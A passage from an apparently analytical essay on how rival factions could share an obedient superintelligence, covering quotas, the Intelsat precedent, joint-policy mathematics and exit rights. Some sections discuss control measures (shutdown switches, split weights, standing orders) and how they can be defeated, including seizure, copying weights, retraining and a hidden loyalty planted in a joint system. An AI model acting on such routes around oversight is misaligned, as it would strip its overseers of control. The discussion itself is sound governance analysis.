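The proofs assume that each user cares only about its own tasks. If A also wants B to fail, A can sometimes gain by lying about its needs. In the example with 9 processors, A could falsely report that each of its tasks needs 2 processors. The rule would then give each user half the processors, and A would drop from 3 tasks to 2.25 and B from 2 to 1.5. A loses 0.75 of a task and B loses 0.5, so A benefits from the lie if it values stopping one of B's tasks more than 1.5 times as much as running one of its own.

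At that level of hostility, A would also prefer a separate half, because B would then do less, so sharing incentives fail along with strategyproofness. Envy-freeness fails only at a somewhat higher level of hostility. If A and B swapped holdings, A could run only half a task and B only one, so A would want the swap if it minded each of B's tasks more than two and a half times as much as it valued each of its own. Pareto optimality still holds if B is indifferent to what A does, because A cannot gain without B losing. If B is hostile too, both may prefer to leave a quarter of the processors idle so that the other does less.

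A user can sometimes harm a rival without losing anything. Parkes and colleagues give an example with five users and three resources in which the first user pretends to need a resource it has no use for. The resource then runs out early and shuts out the third user, whose dominant share falls from a half to a third, while the first user loses nothing. They use the example to show that one user can help another by lying, but a user could tell the same lie to hurt a rival. This is possible only when some users have no need at all for certain resources.

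However much A lies, an honest B never gets less done than it could with its own separate share. A's false reports can still destroy the benefit of pooling, so hostile factions have little reason to pool. The rule also doesn't stop factions from using their legitimate quotas to do harm. For example, A could use its half to build mines in C's wilderness.

Adding hardware can also reduce a faction's allocation. If somebody doubles the memory in the standard example to 36 GB, processors become as scarce for A as memory. A now receives half the processors and runs 4.5 tasks, but B drops from 2 tasks to 1.5. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no rule can always prevent such losses while keeping both Pareto optimality and the guarantee of a fair share. A superintelligence would probably expand its hardware continually, so a faction could lose capacity because someone else added more of a resource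 it was not short of. The factions might want a promise that nobody's allocation will fall in absolute terms, but they would have to accept some waste to get it.

The rule also assumes that users can run a fraction of a task. If C needed a quarter of all the robots at once for a single dam removal, a fifth would be useless to it. Parkes and colleagues prove that when tasks can't be divided, no rule can combine strategyproofness with Pareto optimality and sharing incentives. C could save its unused hours and use them all at once, but then the factions would need rules for lending and returning capacity, and those rules can create new opportunities to lie.

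### Intelsat: votes that followed use

Intelsat, the consortium of states that built the first global network of communications satellites, tied all three kinds of share together. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, the interim agreements its founders signed in 1964 set votes by expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, partly because a rule counted long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. Its share could fall as new members joined, but not below 50.5%.

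Supermajority rules gave the other members some protection. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan held exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

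The allies accepted American dominance partly because the agreements committed everyone to renegotiate. The permanent treaty took effect in 1973 and was published in the United Nations' treaty series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). It gave each member an investment share equal to its percentage of total use, so a member that used more had to put in more capital and received more of the returns. A member's votes depended on the part of its share that came from international calls and a few kinds of domestic traffic. But no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was split equally among the others.

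Members of this system paid for the capacity they used, at the same rate for each type of service, instead of receiving fixed quotas. Extra use was an expensive way to gain votes because members had to pay for it and it brought a duty to invest. If A, B and C tied votes to use but charged nothing for it, each would have a reason to invent work for the machines, like the users at the search company. Even with charges, the richest faction could afford to run more than it needed.

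The 1973 rules also gave members a procedure for setting up regional systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed. The assembly of member states could respond to their plans with recommendations. Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional networks such as Eutelsat and Arabsat followed in the 1980s. Forethought reports that competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices everywhere, because it had to charge everyone the same. Its members privatised it in 2001.

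Intelsat suggests that rivals for influence can share an expensive system for decades under unequal votes. It is weaker evidence that quotas would keep rivals from splitting a superintelligence, because unhappy members could eventually launch their own satellites, and nobody feared that a regional telephone network would let its owners conquer the world. Negotiating temporary terms first and permanent ones later, as Intelsat's members did, might not carry over either. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies could expect better terms later. If A's lead over C were growing, C would do better to insist on permanent terms at the start.

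### A sketch for an international AGI project

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill used Intelsat as the model for an international project to build AGI and then superintelligence. Under his sketch, published by Forethought, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes. Eight other founding countries would share 15%, and countries that stay out but refrain from training their own advanced models would receive 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get profits but no votes.

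For the few major decisions that need the partners' consent, the sketch requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). But the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the treaty's rule, if companies bought the whole 23% and their votes dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, which is enough to make every major decision by itself.

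MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and distribute pieces to the founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them. These measures are mainly in case the United States tries to take over the data centres once AGI exists.

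These rules cover votes and profits in detail, but nobody gets a quota of use. Countries outside the project that behave well could buy access to some of the models, and members could buy advanced chips. A member that wanted a fifth of the system's time for its own purposes would have to persuade the project to sell it. To adapt the sketch for A, B and C, somebody would have to add quotas of use, the part that concerns them most.

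The draft treaty has no withdrawal terms, so it does not specify what would happen to a departing member's equity, data centres or piece of the weights. If four founders left and kept their pieces, the remaining five could not unlock the model. Intelsat allowed members to leave, and the Republic of China did so in 1976 on three months' notice, but leaving with a share of a superintelligence would have much larger consequences than ending a telephone contract.

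The draft is labelled an interim arrangement, and the members must agree on definitive terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It contains no fallback if they miss the deadline, so the country that controls most of the votes and half the machines would probably benefit from delay.

### Which orders a quota allows

A quota limits how much each faction may ask of the system, but it doesn't establish which requests are forbidden to everyone. Without further rules, faction A could use its half of the system to look for a way to take over the other half.

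The Intelsat treaty treated these two questions separately, with one set of rules for how much capacity each user received and another for which services the satellites could provide. Members could use the system for specialised purposes such as navigation or weather research, "other than for military purposes". But ordinary telephone lines were open to the public, and in the 1960s the American Department of Defense had wanted to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages. A superintelligence's work is even harder to sort into civilian and military, because the same chemistry research could lead to a medicine or a poison.

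A single system makes inspection easier. If A broke a weapons project into twenty harmless-looking orders, the same operator would receive all twenty and might recognise the pattern. After a partition, B and C would need A's permission to see any of them. But easier inspection also means less privacy, and B would not want A to learn about its unfinished medicines through the inspectors.

The factions would also need a way to change the list of forbidden requests. Suppose they required two thirds of the votes, as in MacAskill's draft. A could ban C's projects with B's support (80% together) or B's projects with C's support (70%), but B and C have only 50% together and could not ban A's. Requiring unanimity would protect B and C from unfair bans, but A could then block a ban on a new weapon that it alone was building. The factions could give the decision to a neutral overseer, but they would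 first have to agree on one.

Even legal orders can conflict. If A tells the system to build a road and C tells it to remove the road, both can use up their quotas for years without achieving anything. To prevent this, the factions would also have to divide territory or subjects, or let somebody decide which order takes priority.

### Who runs the allocator and who houses the machines

Whoever runs the allocator, the software that assigns machine time, has many ways to favour one side. C could receive exactly 20% of the hours but always on the oldest chips, or its urgent orders could be put at the back of the queue. In Intelsat's early years, an American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites. The other members insisted on moving the management to Intelsat itself, and the transition lasted until 1979. They also had the general rules for allotting capacity decided at a meeting where each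 member's representative had one vote, regardless of how much capacity the member used. C could ask for something similar, though B and C could then always outvote A.

The manager of a superintelligence would have far more power than COMSAT had. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that the head of a private AGI company could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, or ignore them. If the superintelligence is obedient, the factions could reduce this danger by having it allocate its own capacity under a standing order that only all three together could change. It would then refuse the manager's request to move C to the back of the queue. But this protects C only as long as nobody can retrain the system or replace it with a copy that lacks the order.

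Whether the quotas hold depends largely on who has the machines. If A houses all of them, it can cut the connection to B and C, who will get their quotas only if A keeps its word. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres over several countries, so that a government that seizes those at home doesn't get the rest and may lose its assets abroad. Wide ownership would help too, since powerful people inside the host country would stand to lose money from a seizure.

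Shutdown switches offer another kind of protection. In Bostrom's version, several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. If A, B and C required two messages out of three, B and C could withhold theirs to stop A from using the machines by itself, but C alone could not extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept foreign switches on its data centres and mentions a milder alternative, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if the others broke the agreement.

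A switch is most useful before a seizure has succeeded. Once A has guards around the building and engineers inside, it may be able to remove the switch, and a superintelligence that obeyed A's orders would be good at such work. Splitting up the weights has a similar limit, because the weights must be unlocked for the system to run, and a host might copy them then. If B and C did destroy the machines in time, they would also destroy their own quotas.

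C would be safer if it housed a fifth of the hardware on its own territory. A could then seize the half that it houses, but this would only free it from the common rules, without giving it more capacity than its quota already allowed. C could keep using its fifth if it also had the unlocked weights. The factions would then have a partition that none of them had agreed to.

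## The case for keeping one system and compromising inside it

Opponents of division would keep a single superintelligence and give it one policy that takes every faction's wishes into account. Critch worked out part of the mathematics of such policies in 2017, hoping to make a joint system more attractive than an arms race, which would leave both sides less time to make their systems safe.

A joint policy, like a division, needs only one agreement. If A, B and C settle in advance how much each faction's wishes count, the system can work out how much to spend on space, medicine and forests without a vote that could deadlock.

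### How the weights shift

A single system could give each faction a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum of their utilities, where a faction's utility measures how good it considers an outcome. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, this is the right form of policy if the factions share the same beliefs, but Critch showed that it fails when they disagree about the facts.

*Servant of Many Masters* gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives their preferences fixed and roughly equal weights, it cuts the cake in half and each owner gets 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, which is in effect a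 bet between them. Each owner then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy, although neither cares about the colour itself.

The general rule follows from writing out what the parties want before the system has observed anything. A joint policy is Pareto optimal if it maximises a weighted sum of what each party expects to get, and each party calculates that expectation with its own beliefs. Each expectation is an average over everything the system might observe. For two parties, the part of the sum that concerns a particular observation o is

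w(A) × P(A, o) × E(A, o) + w(B) × P(B, o) × E(B, o)

Here w(A) is A's starting weight, P(A, o) is the probability A gave to the observation o, and E(A, o) is how well A would then expect to do. Once the system has observed o, this is the only part of the sum it can still affect, so it acts as if it had multiplied each party's weight by the probability that party gave to o. Critch proved that this also holds at every later step and for any number of parties.

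Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives a test factory in orbit a 0.9 probability of working while B gives it 0.3. If the factory works, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. After five such observations, the ratio is 3⁵, or 243 to 1, and B has about 0.4% of the weight.

B might still accept this policy, because by its own beliefs it expects to gain. If the factory fails, which B considers 70% likely, B's weight rises to 87.5%. B's expected weight after the test is therefore 0.7 × 87.5% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 69%. A's expected weight by its own beliefs is also about 69%, so each has a reason to sign, even though they cannot both be right.

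Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B learned that A had secretly run tests, B should change its mind about the factory instead of betting on it. B might even give up some of its weight in return for A's data. The parties also have reasons to lie, for example by exaggerating how well they would do without a deal, and Critch leaves that problem to later work.

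The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. Even a policy that served A alone would be Pareto optimal. So the factions would still have to bargain over the weights, and a faction that could do better with its own system would refuse a low weight.

### One consensus system instead of two camps

In March 2026, Oscar Delaney made a broader case for a joint system in a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), the forum summary of Moorhouse's article on early agreements. Delaney was less hopeful than Moorhouse about a world with two separate systems, and worried about war, threats and a wasteful race to use up the resources of space. He proposed that the United States and China build a single "consensus" superintelligence, with each having some influence in its "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of different moral views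 inside one agent.

Delaney's main claim is that trades between moral views are easier inside one agent than between two. Dai (2008) had suggested a possible reason in *trade or merge?*. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting managers and staff to serve the company's interests instead of their own. Two AI systems could avoid both sets of problems by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new system only once, while they were building it.

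Dai suggested blending the two systems' beliefs as well as their goals. Critch's later theorem implies that this leaves parties with different beliefs worse off than they could be, because the best compromise must judge each party's goals by that party's own beliefs.

A, B and C already have one obedient system, so they could get these benefits without a merger. For example, animal welfarists and deep ecologists could both be about 60% satisfied if they agreed on which wild animals to remove. As separate landowners, or as partners who vote on everything, they would have to negotiate species by species. A joint system with information on how much each side cared about each species could make thousands of trades between them by itself.

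Delaney prefers a more ambitious version, in which the two countries agree on a few moral principles or a method of reflection, train the system on many Western and Chinese texts, and let it act as it sees fit. Each government presumably believes its own view is correct, so it expects the system to end up agreeing. As in Critch's bets, the disagreement increases what both sides expect to gain. But the system would no longer have to obey the governments, so a government whose view it rejected could not overrule it.

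Delaney admits that the proposal is politically unlikely, but thinks it is nearly as feasible as splitting future resources, because the two countries might need a jointly built AI to enforce a split anyway. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replied that countries willing to cooperate on superintelligence should first agree not to build one until most people agree on how to make it safe. The objection is serious for two governments that are still racing, but it comes too late for A, B and C.

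### What a split might waste

Dividing the machines might also make them less productive. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, notes that companies usually stop growing at some point, even in industries that favour size, because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved. Employees have their own aims, hide information and need supervision. Copies of one AGI that all serve the same person would have no such conflicts, so a company run by them could grow much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of a single AGI should not control the whole economy.

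Keeping one system avoids a loss that comes from setting prices separately. Suppose that after a partition A owns the only source of a metal, and B is the only maker of a medicine that needs one unit of the metal per dose. The metal costs 20 a unit to mine, B has no other costs, and customers buy 100 − p doses at price p. A single owner of both businesses would charge 60, sell 40 doses and earn 1,600. If A and B each set a price to maximize their own profit, A charges B 60 for the metal and B charges customers 80. They sell only 20 doses, half as many, and together earn 1,200. A and B could avoid the loss by agreeing on a quantity and sharing the profit, but each would have a reason to mislead the other about its costs.

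The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* goes further and argues that a unified intelligence would not need prices, contracts or property rights internally. A copy that learned something about proteins could send the relevant weights to the others as easily as sending a file. Commenters doubted that it would be so easy. Copies that keep learning from different jobs may become too different to exchange skills directly, and each job also needs its own background information. One commenter compared taking weights from another AI to importing outside software, which is expensive to integrate and may be unsafe. The safety problem would be much worse after a partition, because B could not be sure what else A had put in the weights.

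In the discussion under Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that large organisations are also slow for reasons unrelated to selfishness. For example, a company's plan may be too complicated to explain to everyone who works on it. Shah added that the divisions of one giant firm no longer compete with outsiders, so it is harder to tell which of them are inefficient. Dai answered that the firm could keep separate accounts and close the divisions that lost money. But if only one division did each job, the firm would have no replacement for a division it closed. Dai also recalled that many intellectuals once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

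The argument has a larger gap for A, B and C, because Dai assumes that all the copies serve one person or a small, highly coordinated group, and the three factions are neither. If the factions held capacity shares, A's copies and B's copies would work for rivals and might keep secrets from each other much as separate systems would. The factions would get the full savings only if every copy followed the same joint policy. Economies of scale therefore favour a compromise like Critch's over both quotas and partition.

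### Building together and running separately

The factions could keep some of these savings even if they divided the machines. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries merge the talent and knowledge of two of their leading AI companies into a single laboratory, nicknamed OpenSeek after OpenAI and DeepSeek, and fund it well enough to stay ahead of all others.

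The two countries chose a joint laboratory because they considered the alternatives worse. A race could end with one country at the other's mercy, and the country falling behind might attack while it still could. An agreement to stop developing AI, like those on nuclear missiles, would deprive both countries of its medical and economic benefits. They could promise to share their best models, but either might secretly keep a better one. If they jointly owned the world's best laboratory, neither would have to rely on the other's promise.

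The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each commanded by its own country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running these models roughly equally, because a country gets little from the world's best model if its rival can run 10,000 times as many copies.

Goldstein and Salib therefore support joint development but would divide the use of what it produces. A, B and C could copy this by training each new generation together and running it on separate machines. This would avoid the cost of separate training. But each faction would have its own superintelligence from the first day, so the arrangement would protect them only while the joint laboratory stayed ahead of anything a faction could build with it in secret.

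### Goods that everyone values a little

Another argument for staying together concerns things that many people want but nobody wants to provide alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. An owner can use it for a personal project, such as simulating copies of themselves, or for something that everyone values, such as a civilisation of happy people. Each owner values a galaxy used for their own project 1,000 times as much as one used for the common good, and doesn't care about anyone else's project.

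Let a galaxy spent on the common good be worth 1 to every owner. A galaxy spent on an owner's own project is then worth 1,000 to that owner alone. An individual owner's result depends on what everyone else does:

| | The others fund the common good | The others fund their own projects |
|---|---|---|
| This owner funds the common good | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| This owner funds a personal project | 1,000,999 | 1,000 |

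If everyone funds the common good, each owner ends up with 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, measured by their own selfish standards. But whatever the others do, each owner gains 999 by switching back to the personal project, so owners acting separately will all fund their own projects. A single system that gave every owner equal weight would fund the common good, because a galaxy used that way adds 1,000,000 to the total and one used for a personal project adds only 1,000.

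Separate owners could try a contract under which nobody pays unless enough others do. If all million had to sign, one stubborn or confused person could ruin it, and if only 90% had to, people would be tempted to let others sign. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people value the common good 1% as much as their own projects, each signs with a probability of about 89.5% in equilibrium, and the contract reaches its threshold only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the common good 0.001% as much, the contract almost never succeeds, even though each signer would pay $1 for something worth $900 to them. Some people might also change their values in advance so that nobody would bother asking them to contribute.

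Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for the common goods they vote for. It warns against a world of millions of independent communities with no way to make anyone contribute.

Three factions are a much easier case. Suppose A, B and C own 50%, 30% and 20% of all resources, and each values a unit of resources spent on the common good at a fraction m of a unit spent on its own project. A gets 0.5 from spending everything on its own project and m if all three fund the common good, so A gains only if m is above 0.5. The thresholds for B and C are 0.3 and 0.2. If m were 0.6, A would be 20% better off, B twice as well off and C three times as well off. If m were 0.001, as in Forethought's example, all three would prefer their own projects. Three parties could also use a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. None of them could then get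 the common good without contributing, though A might demand better terms because it has the least to gain.

If the factions are countries whose citizens own the galaxies, much of the benefit would remain after a partition. Suppose 500,000 of the million owners live in A, 300,000 in B and 200,000 in C. Even if the other two contributed nothing, each country could tax its own citizens for the common good and make them better off, by a factor of 500 in A, 300 in B and 200 in C. Moral public goods are therefore a strong reason not to break a superintelligence into a million pieces, but a much weaker reason to keep three countries under one command.

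The result also depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their money to good causes, however much good a dollar does. If this remained true, they would not spend more on common goods when those became cheaper. The most popular common good might also be worthless or harmful. Forethought gives leaving large parts of space as nature preserves as one example of a worthless common good, though C might well consider this the best use for them.

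### How little a compromise can leave

A faction's weight in a joint policy can differ from its share of the resources. Suppose A, B and C all want computing time for their own projects and value it in proportion to the amount. If they set the weights at 50%, 30% and 20%, an hour of computing adds 0.5 to the weighted sum when A gets it, 0.3 when B does and 0.2 when C does. The system maximises the sum by giving every hour to A. Equal weights would make all splits equally good, so the factions would need a separate rule to choose one. If they all valued computing time by its logarithm instead, the original weights would give them 50%, 30% and 20% of it. Critch recognises the difficulty and suggests slightly adjusting the parties' utility functions so that the weights determine a single compromise.

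The shifting weights create a second danger, which is that one side can lose everything after a few wrong predictions. A and B gave 60 and 20 points to Earth, 10 and 50 to the distant galaxies, and 30 each to research computing. With equal weights, A gets Earth, B gets the galaxies, and computing is a tie. If the first test factory works, A's points count three times as much as B's. A then gets the computing too, but B keeps the galaxies, because 50 is more than 3 × 10. If a second factory works, A's points count nine times as much, and B loses the galaxies as well, because 9 × 10 is more than 50. With a separate share, B would have kept the galaxies however badly it had misjudged the factories.

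B accepted the policy because it expected to win these bets, but by now it would probably want to leave. A cautious faction can partly protect itself, because Critch's theorem allows any utility function, including one that assigns ruin a very low value. If A and B both had logarithmic utility in resources, B would still have 0.4% of them after five bad predictions. The factions could also guarantee each other a minimum, but they would have to give up some of the bets that both wanted to make. The larger the minimum, the closer the joint policy comes to a fixed capacity share.

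Separate holders could arrange many of the same bargains by contract. They could bet on the test factory, trade galaxies for computing time or pool resources for something they all value. In Forethought's article on early agreements, Moorhouse also suggests that rival powers merge only the functions they both have, as the members of the European Union did with trade policy, competition rules and, for some of them, currency. A and B could likewise run a common power grid but keep separate commands. Such contracts would be harder to negotiate and enforce than trades inside one agent. Neither Delaney nor Dai estimates how much harder, which matters because superintelligent negotiators might make the difference small.

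A joint system also gives the factions a single target to capture. Moorhouse observes that if the parties build an enforcer strong enough to be credible, capturing it becomes "the highest-stakes game in town". The same is true of a joint superintelligence that controls everything the factions own. He thinks an AI system the parties design together could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, and Dai's single check during construction relies on a similar hope. If that check were sound, a joint system would be safer than any human institution with the same power. But if A's engineers built a secret loyalty into the system and B and C missed it, A would gain control of everything at once, and B and C would have no superintelligence of their own.

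## The right of a losing faction to leave with its share

A faction that keeps losing under joint command would be in a stronger position if it could leave. With an exit right, C could stay while joint command suited it, and otherwise leave with 20% of the hardware and perhaps a copy of the model. A and B would have to consider this whenever they outvoted C. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether such a right makes a union fairer or breaks it up. Nearly all of them had firms, towns or states in mind, so their arguments need some adjusting for a superintelligence.

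### Exit and voice

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality, and would have complained the most, are often the first to leave. But a complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave.

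C is the only faction that cares much about ecosystems. If it left, nobody inside the joint system would object to A and B damming a river. As long as C stays, A and B have a strong reason to listen to it, because they would lose a fifth of the hardware if it left.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick based a political ideal on the right to leave. He thought people differed too much for one kind of community to suit them all, so he imagined a framework in which they could found many kinds. A community could impose strict rules on its members as long as they were free to go. Nozick also expected competition to protect people, because communities that wanted the same person would bid for that person, up to the amount they expected to gain. C lacks this protection because there is no other superintelligence for it to join. If A and B won't treat it well, it has to manage with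 a smaller system of its own.

### What C could take and what the others would lose

How C would do by itself depends on how much a system loses by being smaller. Suppose that a fraction k of the joint hardware produces

value = k^1.5

Suppose a system's value is its share of the total capacity raised to the power 1.5, an invented exponent that represents fairly strong economies of scale. The whole system is then worth 1, and half of it only 0.35. If C leaves with 20%, its system is worth 0.2^1.5 = 0.089, and A and B keep one worth 0.8^1.5 = 0.716. The two systems are worth 0.805 together, so C's exit destroys about a fifth of the total value.

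If the factions had been sharing the value in proportion to their hardware, C was getting 0.20 and A and B together were getting 0.80. C would lose 0.11 by leaving, so the right to leave protects it only from being cut below about 0.09, which is less than half its current share. But A and B would lose 0.08 if C left, so C can demand up to that much on top of its 0.20 in return for staying. C could end up with anything from 0.09 to 0.28, depending on who bluffs better. If the two sides split the avoided loss equally, C would get about 0.19, close to its proportional share.

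The factions could not all collect the full value that their presence adds, although Nozick's bidding would allow each of them to do so. The system would produce 0.65 less without A, 0.41 less without B and 0.28 less without C. These amounts add up to 1.34, more than the whole system is worth.

A and B could instead promise C enough hardware to be as well off after leaving as it was inside. C would need 34% of the machines to produce 0.20 by itself. That would leave A and B with a system worth 0.53 instead of the 0.80 they had before, so they are unlikely to agree.

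With constant returns, where value equals k, most of these difficulties disappear. C has 0.20 whether it stays or leaves, so A and B cannot exploit it, and they lose nothing if it leaves. The table repeats the calculation for several exponents.

| Exponent | C alone | A and B without C | Value destroyed | Most that C's threat could cost A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | None | None |
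| 1.2 | 0.145 | 0.765 | 0.090 | 0.035 |
| 1.5 | 0.089 | 0.716 | 0.195 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.160 |

An exit right therefore protects C least, and gives it the most opportunity to blackmail the others, when the factions gain most from staying together. Nobody knows the correct exponent for a superintelligence. It is probably close to 1 if the work consists of many separate tasks and higher if each system has to train its own successors.

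### How an unused right can restrain a majority

The economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith argued in 1987 that a right to secede matters even if nobody uses it. In their model, a ruling group taxes everyone else and keeps the money. If the taxpayers can form their own state without moving, which Buchanan and Faith call internal exit, the rulers have to keep taxes low enough that leaving isn't worthwhile. A later note, *The Theory of `Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)*, corrects an error in the model, which left out the effect of separation on markets and therefore on private incomes. C has a similar worry, because it would get 0.09 only if it could still buy energy and spare parts, and its former partners might be the only sellers.

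*Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* (Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, 2025) models two states deciding whether to form a federation. The model can represent the factions if A and B act as a bloc. In this example, C alone produces 9 units a year and the bloc alone produces 72, roughly as in the calculation with the exponent of 1.5, and together they produce 100. Each year, either the bloc or C proposes how to divide the 100 units. The other side can refuse, but then each side produces only what it could alone, minus 4 units lost to the deadlock.

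Without an exit right, the bloc offers C only 9 − 4 = 5 units whenever it makes the proposal, because C would get no more by refusing. In its own years, C offers the bloc 68 and keeps 32. If the bloc makes the proposal in 90% of years, C can expect an average of

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 32 = 7.7

units a year. Since C could have 9 alone, it won't join, even though joining would create 19 extra units for the two sides to share. The bloc could promise to be more generous, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once C was inside. Economists call this a commitment problem: a deal would suit everyone, but at least one party cannot be trusted to keep it later.

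Now suppose that C may leave, that each side would lose 2 units once if it did, and that both sides value next year's units at 90% of this year's. C would leave if offered 5, so the bloc has to offer about 6.5. This raises C's average to slightly more than 9, which is just enough for it to join. C benefits from the right to leave even though it never uses it. With the right, C is willing to join if it expects to make the proposal in at least 8% of years, compared with about 15% without it.

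In 1947, Burma's smaller ethnic groups similarly agreed to join a federation with the Burman majority only if they could leave later, and the new constitution gave them that right. Leventoglu and colleagues count only four national constitutions that explicitly allow secession today: those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. By contrast, 60% of the treaties in a sample of 142 that they cite had an exit clause.

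One of their explanations is that weak states don't believe a federation would let them leave easily, so federations that depend on such a promise never form. Members of a treaty remain independent states, and it is usually hard to force one to stay. A, B and C could end up in either position. If each keeps its own machines at home and only connects them to the others, C can probably leave when it wants to. If they move everything into data centres in A's territory, C's ability to leave depends largely on A's goodwill.

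### Threats and hurdles

In *Constitutionalism and Secession*, Sunstein (1991) argued against putting a right to secede into a constitution. A group that can leave has less reason to persuade its opponents or accept defeat, and it can threaten to leave to get its way on unrelated matters. This greatly raises the stakes of everyday decisions, since any of them could end the union. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* traces part of this argument to Hirschman, whose work suggests that a minority that can easily leave may stop trying to change the group from within. In C's case, a routine vote on the forest budget could become a negotiation over whether the joint system survives.

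Sunstein thought that federalism, checks and balances, civil rights and courts could deal with most of the good reasons for secession. For C, the nearest equivalents are a guaranteed capacity share and control over the wilderness. Leventoglu and colleagues agree that such measures can sometimes replace an exit right. But a guarantee of specific rights covers only the interests its drafters foresaw, and it may depend on a court to enforce it. An exit right has neither limitation, which could be a major advantage for factions that cannot predict what they will care about once a superintelligence has transformed the world.

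The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied to Sunstein that a constitution can make secession difficult without making it impossible. The United States can amend its constitution only with large majorities in Congress and among the states. Ethiopia applies the same idea to secession by requiring two supermajorities and a waiting period. Daniel Weinstock also defended a right to secede through a demanding procedure in *Constitutionalizing the right to secede* (2001). IDEES's *Proceduralizing territorial conflicts in the name of constitutionalism* cites his work in describing Quebec as the leading example of how the law can channel a very emotional dispute. Canada's Supreme Court had held that Quebec could secede through negotiation and a constitutional amendment.

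Hurdles make bluffing harder. If C needed the support of two thirds of its own members and then had to wait a year, it could not plausibly threaten to leave over every budget. But hurdles also increase the losses from leaving, which weakens the protection in Leventoglu and colleagues' model. Suppose each side would lose 4 units if C left, instead of 2, as much as it would lose in a year of deadlock. If the bloc still makes the proposal in 90% of years, C's average falls to about 8.9, which is better than 7.7, but C would again prefer to stay out. With a loss of 4, the right makes C no more willing to join than it would be without it. The factions would therefore do better with hurdles that take time or votes but leave C's machines running.

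The commanders should also settle openly whether a faction may leave, even if they decide to forbid it. Ginsburg (2019) found that ambiguous constitutions let secessionist movements gather support and lead to more violence, without making secession any more likely to succeed. Three commanders of a superintelligence could also fight because each had read a vague agreement in its own favour, although their situation differs from that of a country facing secession.

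### Bets that the loser can walk away from

An exit right can also prevent the factions from making useful bets with each other. Critch's joint policy amounts to a series of such bets, because it shifts weight to whoever predicts better. In the cake example, Alice and Bob each expected 27 from betting the whole cake on its colour and 20 from an equal split. Suppose either can leave at any time with half the cake. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob loses the bet and leaves with his half, and if it is green, Alice does. Both always get 20, so a right meant to protect them lowers each one's expected value by 7.

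A smaller guarantee, such as letting the loser leave with a quarter of the cake, would preserve part of the bet. If satisfaction rises evenly between no cake (0), half a cake (20) and a whole one (30), the loser's quarter is worth 10 and the winner's three quarters are worth 25. Each side gives itself a 90% chance of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5.

Economies of scale can make some bets binding even with a full exit right, because both parties lose value by leaving. Suppose A and B own a system in equal halves and either can leave with half the machines. With constant returns, half the machines are worth 0.50 outside, so a party that loses any bet will leave. With the exponent of 1.5, they are worth only 0.35. B would then stay after a bet that cut its part from 0.50 to 0.40, but would leave after one that cut it to 0.25.

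The factions could also adjust each leaver's share to the results of its bets. But after five wrong predictions about A's test factories, B would have only 0.4% of the weight, and the right to leave with 0.4% of the machines would be of little use to it. A limit on stakes seems more practical. If the factions could bet only a tenth of their shares, in line with the cap Moorhouse suggests for early deals, C could lose every bet and still leave with 18% of the hardware.

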